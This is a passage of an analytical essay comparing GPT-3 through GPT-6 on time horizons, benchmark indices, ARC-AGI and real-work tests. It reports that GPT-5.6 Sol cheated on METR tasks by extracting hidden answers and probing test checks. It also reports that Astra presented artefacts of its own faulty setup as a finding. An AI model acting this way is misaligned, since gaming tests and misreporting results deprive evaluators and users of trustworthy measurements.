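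The near tie depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. Its estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased from 25-fold to 61-fold, with a doubling every 148 days. Using the old estimate for GPT-3, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 falls to 24-fold, with a doubling every 224 days. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had modestly inflated recent models' horizons, but if GPT-5's estimate were cut by 20%, its gain over GPT-4 would still be about 49-fold.

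The GPT-3 figure is also uncertain, because *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, lists it under davinci-002, a model OpenAI released in 2023 to replace the original. If davinci-002 was better than the 2020 model, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than 36-fold.

A statistical objection supports the same conclusion. Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do a 3-minute task can nearly do a 30-minute one. It rises much more between 30 minutes and five hours, although going from 3 to 30 minutes is also a tenfold increase in time.

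About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall within this easy stretch, compared with about a fifth to a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Excluding the stretch entirely leaves a gain of about 13-fold for GPT-4 and 5- to 7-fold for GPT-5, which makes GPT-4 the larger step again. This overcorrects, however, because the stretch is nearly but not completely flat.

The confidence intervals are too wide to show which of the two steps was larger. Combining the most extreme values for the revised tasks would put GPT-5's gain anywhere from 17-fold to 300-fold. The true uncertainty is smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unrepresentative set would often distort both estimates in the same direction. Still, the data support calling the two gains roughly equal much better than they support ranking them.

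### METR's figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

After GPT-5, METR's tasks also began to get too easy for the models. METR (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated in its February progress report. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that just five tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

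GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
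|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. The gain over GPT-5's 214 minutes could be 3-fold or more than 75-fold, so Sol's horizon is almost useless for judging whether progress was speeding up.

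*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new measurements include much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The best models' horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

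If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 11 times GPT-5's on the revised tasks. That multiple is smaller than in either earlier step, but Astra came only 392 days after GPT-5, so the horizon doubled about every 112 days, a much faster pace than before. The multiple could easily be 7 or 20, since the two figures come from different sets of tasks and "about a work week" is a round number.

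All of these figures are for 50% reliability, but an employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon was less than a fifth as long. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so under a stricter standard models reach a given task length later, but the pace of growth doesn't change much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. If GPT-5's fitted curve held at 99% reliability, its horizon would be about half a minute.

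METR's tasks are also limited almost entirely to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids timing people by joining existing benchmarks together. Suppose GPT-4 and o1 both took an easy test, and o1 and GPT-5 both took a hard one. The results for o1 then connect the two tests, so one can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even if they have no useful test in common. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula for a similar index built from mathematics questions:

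P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting software finds the values that best match all the results. For example, if d is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would get the question right 27% of the time, and one with an ability of 150 would get it right 73% of the time. Models at 190 and 210 would get it right 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, so the same 20-point difference in ability changes the result by only 0.6 percentage points. To work around this saturation, the general index gives harder tests most of the influence at the top of the scale.

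Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point has no meaning outside the scale, and GPT-5's 150 doesn't make it 19% more able than GPT-4 at 126. These are scores from Epoch AI, using data from September 2026:

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
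| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The data start in 2023, so they can't show whether GPT-4 was a bigger step than GPT-5. On this measure, OpenAI's models improved at least as fast after GPT-5 as they had between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4, a gain of about 10 points a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained another 11 points in 11 months.

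Across all companies, the best score rose by 6 points a year for models without a reasoning stage and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. Sol scored about two points below the trend line for reasoning models, well within the normal scatter. Most of the acceleration therefore came before GPT-5, when OpenAI released o1 and o3.

To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of them (the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML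 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a change reliably.

The date of the acceleration is less certain. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It also found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Either the method can't date the change to within a few months or reasoning models are only part of the explanation.

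An acceleration is better evidence that AGI is near than steady improvement would have been, because fewer people expected it. But the three measures that show it are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### GPT-6 Astra's launch results

When OpenAI launched Astra, its own table of results could have supported a claim of stagnation or of a revolution. On the general index from Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. Here are some of the other results in the table, with the share of Sol's errors that Astra eliminated:

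| Test | Sol | Astra | Gain in points | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 54% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 28% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 26% |
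| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 5% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 | 1% |

Astra gained 1.4 points on both GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE, but it eliminated a quarter of the remaining errors on GPQA Diamond and a twentieth on DeepSWE. By the share of errors eliminated, its gain on GPQA Diamond was about as large as its 23-point gain on AutomationBench. Points are more useful to someone who wants to hand over office work and cares how many jobs the model finishes, but errors matter more to someone who has to check every answer.

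The gain on ARC-AGI-3 overstates the typical gain because Sol had failed nearly all of the test. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched it. Astra led Sol by 92 points with OpenAI's own setup, but by 55 with the standard software.

The tie on the general index lasted only a few days. The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from the index as saturated and added two harder tests of professional work. It then replaced a banking test with its own version of AutomationBench and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53 and Sol at 47. The gap had grown from 0.3 points to 6, mostly because the tests had changed.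 Raschka, who collects these scores, warns against comparing them across versions of the index for this reason.

The new index still averages large gains with losses. On the new Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. Astra also rated about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of projects lasting several weeks, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, a test of economically valuable tasks. Both tests use Elo ratings, as chess does, so a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons and a 45-point lead about 56%. Depending on which one of these tests is used to measure ability, GPT-6 looks either clearly better than GPT-5.6 or slightly worse.

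Scores also don't always reflect improvements in efficiency. At its highest setting, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks. Because OpenAI charges more per token for Astra, each task still cost about 15% more.

### Why the later steps look smaller

People usually compare a new model with the one they were using just before. OpenAI released little between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so GPT-4's time horizon was about nine times that of the model before it. GPT-5's horizon was only about 1.5 times that of o3, which had come out 113 days earlier. That gain was on trend for a horizon that doubles every 190 days. GPT-5 seemed disappointing largely because o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the gain since GPT-4.

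The Capabilities Index shows the same pattern. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro. A subscriber who already used o3-pro would have noticed little difference, but someone who had only used GPT-4o could have moved to a model that scored about 20 points higher in a day, provided that ChatGPT's router sent their questions to the deeper reasoning model.

Competitors now release models more often too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for longer than any other model. By Epoch AI's scores, its lead lasted 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro narrowly passed it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both six weeks later.

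Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because the best public score rises sooner when companies publish each small improvement instead of saving several for one large release. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in daily values between releases, and still found an acceleration.

OpenAI released Astra ten weeks after previewing Sol. If horizons double every 110 days, they should grow about 1.5-fold in ten weeks, whatever version number OpenAI gives the new model. Over the thirteen months since GPT-5, they should grow about 12-fold, close to the 11-fold gain estimated from METR's figures.

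## Whether the gains are general

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index give most of their weight to programming and mathematics. All the common definitions of AGI require breadth, and models could improve on both measures for years while some other ability that AGI requires didn't improve at all. Anyone who extends these trends into the future is assuming that the missing abilities will arrive at the same pace as the ones the models already have.

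### Scores on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ten abilities in its definition, with up to 10 points for each. GPT-4 got 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 got 57.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
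| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | List English palindromes | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Pick the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
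| Hearing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

People do the grading by hand. Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own points. Memory retrieval, for instance, has 6 points for producing words and ideas fluently and 4 for not making up facts. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding made-up facts.

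Seven of the ten abilities improved, so GPT-5's gain was fairly broad. But 10 of the 30 points it gained came from vision and hearing, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 as unable to process images or audio. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 with image input but at first offered the public only text. Adding image and audio input makes a model more general, but a developer can add each only once.

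The other three abilities (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not improve. They accounted for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 needed for a full score. If the total kept rising at its average rate of 12.5 points a year, it would reach 100 in early 2029, but it could not pass 77 unless at least one of these three abilities improved.

Two of the three have probably improved since. The Next Web reports that on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That is still a bad result, but it shows that a model can improve a good deal and still score zero on a coarse scale. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes for a computer task that took Sol 75, which is relevant because some of the speed tasks involve using a mouse. The published ten-ability scores stop at GPT-5, so Astra has no total to compare with GPT-5's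 57.

The total also depends on how the scorer sets the weights, adapts human tests to machines and combines the scores. The underlying theory of human abilities doesn't settle these choices, but it does supply the list of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking that list from a theory that its proponents can't rewrite to suit a model.

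The rule for combining scores matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest part, but they add the scores, so a strong part makes up for a missing one. They concede that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". Multiplying the ten scores would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all ten scores, which implies that a single number is a poor basis for a forecast.

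### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI-1 test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practiced. The solver sees a few pairs of grids made of colored squares, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles may combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context.

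ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't succeed by remembering facts. People can solve all of them. The score takes account of how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games won.

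| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| o3 (preview, December 2024) | 76 to 88% | | |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 10% | |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |

Between 2020 and mid-2024, ARC-AGI-1 showed how a rising average can hide a gap. GPT models went from writing passable paragraphs to passing bar exams, yet their score on these puzzles rose by only five points. It then rose by about 70 points in seven months, when OpenAI trained models to reason before answering. Training on public practice puzzles gave the o3 preview some help, and the higher of its two scores took a very large amount of computation. But later models matched or beat it without using as much. An ability can therefore stay flat for years and still be close to a breakthrough.

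Models also mastered each new version sooner. ARC-AGI-1 took them about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 took about fifteen months. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Less than five months later, Astra passed 60%.

ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes that the model writes. OpenAI's own setup, which produced the better-known score of 99.9%, also keeps hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Even with reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

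Other models gain from better software too. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with software from Nvidia. ChatGPT and Codex already use the two settings, so 99.9% fairly describes what customers can get. It is also a fair measure of Astra's ability, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would play badly. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

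### What playing as efficiently as a person shows

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished. With OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on nearly every level, and about 52% fewer on average.

This is evidence that language models don't always need far more experience than people. Training a GPT model takes trillions of tokens, but once trained, Astra learned the rules of a new game with no more experience of it than an ordinary person needed. It kept its symbolic model of each game in a compact notation it had devised. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added modules for combat and predicting patrols.

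However, the comparison counts actions but not thinking, so a player who reasons for an hour before each move looks as efficient as one who sees the answer at once. The human players also had little reason to save moves. They received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and typically tried about nine games. The bonus rewarded finishing quickly, which may mean pressing buttons to see what happens.

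It is also unclear how familiar Astra was with this kind of game. Developers can build large numbers of practice games cheaply, because a program can both create and grade them. OpenAI states that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves open how much Astra trained on similar games. If it trained on them a lot, its result is weaker evidence of how it would cope with a job that nobody had prepared it for.

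ARC Prize, which declined to call Astra AGI, is now considering tests of open-ended invention.

### Results that a computer can check

GPT models have improved most in fields where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking helps during training because reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a proof checker or a set of software tests can grade millions of attempts. It also helps after training, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and keep one that passes.

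Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a proof checker can identify it. If the model instead has a 1% chance of writing an excellent research proposal, 500 attempts will probably produce about five, but somebody still has to find them among the other 495.

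This may be why the mathematical results of 2026 look so far ahead of everything else. Besides helping to narrow the known gap between infinitely many pairs of primes, Astra improved a term in the bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together and the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version by 12 November, when the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

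Even that proof needed human judgement, because a proof checker can verify that each step follows from earlier ones but can't verify that the formal statement means what physicists intended.

Models don't do equally well on all tasks whose results can be checked. Software can be tested, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Games of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, end in a clear win or loss. According to Epoch AI, Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. AGI doesn't require beating the best players, but the result shows that a model can solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades and still be much worse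 than the best players at a card game.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Much paid work has no automatic grader. Epoch AI tested models on it by giving them its own employees' tasks. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- investigating AI data centers
- planning research

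Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI's staff then graded the work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. If a model met all of them, Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. The paper warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI also could not have used 65% of the output as it stood. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about once in 75 attempts.

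The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at picking up a pattern from examples and at anything that required judgement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one.

Astra's worst mistake came in a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The low limit made that finding invalid, even if every step of the analysis was correct. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would usually suspect the setup on seeing so many blank answers.

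Results were similar in the next round, which tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

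If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's best model gained nothing on this kind of work between September and November, while Anthropic's gained 17 points. OpenAI's lack of progress is therefore not a sign that the whole field has stalled.

The test is limited evidence about AGI. It covers 11 tasks at one small research organization, and the people who set the standard do those jobs themselves. A well-educated adult who had never worked at Epoch AI might also fail every task on the first attempt. New employees normally get comments on a draft and do better the next time, but the models got no comments. The results show that the models can't replace Epoch AI's staff, but not that they fall short of an average adult.

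Epoch AI has already dropped one task from the set, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

A larger test shows the same combination of low scores and fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better agent software, so the models account for only part of the gain. But scores are rising on work that no computer can grade, which counts against the idea that progress is confined to mathematics and code.

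### What notes and long context add

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Developers have since built many workarounds for this weakness. The simplest is a longer context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on a test of finding particular passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

Long jobs can fill even a window of that size. Coding tools such as Codex used to respond by replacing the conversation with a summary, which could lose details like why an earlier fix had failed. Astra's notes and searchable history in Codex are meant to preserve those details.

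These aids seem to work well. The newsletter Latent Space, whose writers used more than 20 billion tokens while testing Astra before its release, reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens of a single agent's work. That much text would fill thousands of million-token context windows. The account is an enthusiastic user's impression, and the count may include the same text read many times. But it is consistent with METR's finding that Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a work week. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that relying on long context fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for software projects.

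Astra may still score zero for storing memories, depending on whether the rules let it search old conversations. The tasks include reminding a user of a grocery list and recalling an address from earlier in the day, and a model with that kind of search could do both. Hendrycks and colleagues would object, because they regard looking something up as a workaround. Allowing search could raise Astra's total by up to 10 points, a third of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

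### What they leave out

A person who practises a skill gets better at it, but a model that takes notes has the same skills as before and can only consult what it wrote. Notes are enough for facts and explicit instructions, such as a customer's address or a rule against changing a certain file. They work less well for anything that is hard to put into words, such as Epoch AI's graphic style, which its designers recognize when they see it. Notes also contain only what the model thought worth recording, and a model that mistakes an effect of its own faulty setup for a discovery will record it as a real finding.

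The two ARC-AGI-3 runs give a rough measure of how much notes leave out. Astra scored 37 points lower when it had only its own notes from earlier moves than when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The standard software had no search function like the one in Codex, so notes may work better in practice. But even in these short games with fixed rules, Astra's notes left out much of what it needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more lasting kind of memory, a small add-on to the model that keeps changing as it gains experience. Their example is a LoRA adapter. A model's parameters are mostly arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

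W′ = W + B × A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B could have 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 10,000 columns. Together they would contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W. A company could in principle keep a separate adapter for each customer and update it every night.

Developers already use adapters like this for ordinary training, so knowing what to learn is a bigger obstacle than storage or cost. Office work is seldom graded, and training a model on its own unchecked output can reinforce its mistakes. New training can also damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A company that tests a model for safety before release would have to worry about thousands of versions that had changed since the test.

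OpenAI's slow substitute is to release a new model every month or two. If users keep running into the same weakness, its staff can collect or build training tasks that target it, and the next release may be better for everyone. This can work for a problem that millions of customers share, but it is little use to a single laboratory with an unusual way of preparing slides.

### One gap after another, or one gap that stays

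The uneven scores fit two accounts of how the GPT models have improved. On the optimistic account, the models have separate weaknesses that developers are fixing one by one. GPT-4 scored 0 on reasoning about unfamiliar problems and GPT-5 scored 7, and models have since overcome the puzzles and games designed to expose this weakness. Models have also begun to hallucinate less. Their performance on freelance projects is at an earlier stage but is improving too. If this continues, memory will eventually improve as well, and its lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is no more discouraging than the flat scores on ARC-AGI-1 were in early 2024.

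Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, although it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He no longer finds that simple errors or hallucinations explain these gaps.

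On the pessimistic account, most of the remaining weaknesses come from a single missing ability, learning from experience without help. Developers close a gap by finding examples and graders for it and training the next model, so the weaknesses become fewer but the models get no better at closing gaps themselves. This would explain why they do well wherever developers can produce graded practice and poorly on the habits and unwritten standards of one workplace. It would also explain the sequence of ARC-AGI scores, since OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 over the summer of 2026 with models that could play the games, and GPT-5.5 itself never learned to play them in that time.

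Patel still holds a version of this view, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He grants that it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects general abilities to come from models that are good enough at AI research to find what current models lack.

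The optimistic account has the better record on tasks that fit into a single session. Astra's efficiency on new games is hard to explain if the models can only repeat what they practised, and people have wrongly called too many gaps permanent to be confident about the next one. But there is no trend to extrapolate for lasting learning, because both scores were zero and the later improvements came mostly from the software around the model.

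None of these tests measures lasting learning directly. ARC-AGI-3's games end within a session, and Epoch AI gave each model one attempt and no comments on its work. A better test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for a month, correct its work as a manager would, and compare its work in the fourth week with its work in the first. A person's work would normally be much better by then. If a GPT model improved as much, with or without changes to its parameters, the main argument for a persistent gap would no longer hold.

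## How much of each generation's gain came from human research labour

If developers fix the models' weaknesses one at a time, part of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 comes from their work. The size of that part matters to a forecast because a company can usually buy chips faster than it can find people who know how to improve a language model. It is hard to estimate because OpenAI added people, chips and new methods at the same time.

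### Who did the work

Research labour covers several jobs. Some researchers look for new methods, such as a better network design or a way to train a model to reason. Engineers test those methods in experiments and keep the final training run going across tens of thousands of chips. Other people, many of whom don't work for an AI company, make the material that models learn from, including filtered text, sample answers and RL environments.

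| Model | Known methods | Known numbers of people | Known data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Google's transformer; OpenAI's scaling laws | 31 authors on the paper | Filtering web pages; adding books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-4 | Training on human rankings; predicting the final error from small runs | More than 200 people credited in the report | Sample answers and rankings |
| GPT-5 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; a router | More than 3,000 employees three months later | Graded tasks, at least in mathematics and coding |
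| GPT-6 Astra | Unspecified research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment | Roughly 4,500 employees two months earlier | Filtering, with no details |

None of these counts measures labour. An author list gives the same credit for a week's help as for two years' work, and it leaves out the Google researchers who invented the transformer in 2017. The later figures cover the whole company. The Information's organization chart of OpenAI showed more than 3,000 people in November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported about 4,500 in March 2026 and a plan to reach 8,000, with many of the new hires in product development and sales. A later version of the chart still showed roughly 4,500 in July (Palazzolo, 2026).

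SemiAnalysis, a trade newsletter, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months therefore came only from post-training and reinforcement learning. It also mentions pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed. If this is right, GPT-5 improved mainly through work on reasoning methods and training tasks, and pretraining work during those months contributed little to it.

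OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. It has not published how much staff time went into any of the four models, what it paid outside experts for each, or how it divided its research chips among projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies for this kind of information, including separate counts of researchers and engineers.

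### The market in expert data and training tasks

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. This work needed careful people but seldom specialists. According to Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, which presents the views of the data supplier Mercor, AI labs began looking around 2024 for software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could build tests and training tasks together. Mercor sells access to such experts, so it has a reason to make the older approach sound obsolete.

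Better evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build RL environments. Several put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software engineering tasks at $20,000. The environment costs extra, at about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. A lab that wants exclusive access pays four or five times as much.

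People also have to write new training tasks as models improve. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, training has no better attempts to reinforce, so buyers typically want tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Once its success rate on a task reaches about 70%, they may replace the task with a harder one. The interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to manage. They had to make sure that contractors weren't using a language model to write the tasks, and to find loopholes that let a model get a high score without doing the job.

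In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. If half the money went to the experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for five million hours of work, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year, none of whom would appear in Anthropic's headcount. Counting a lab's employees could therefore miss a large part of its research labour.

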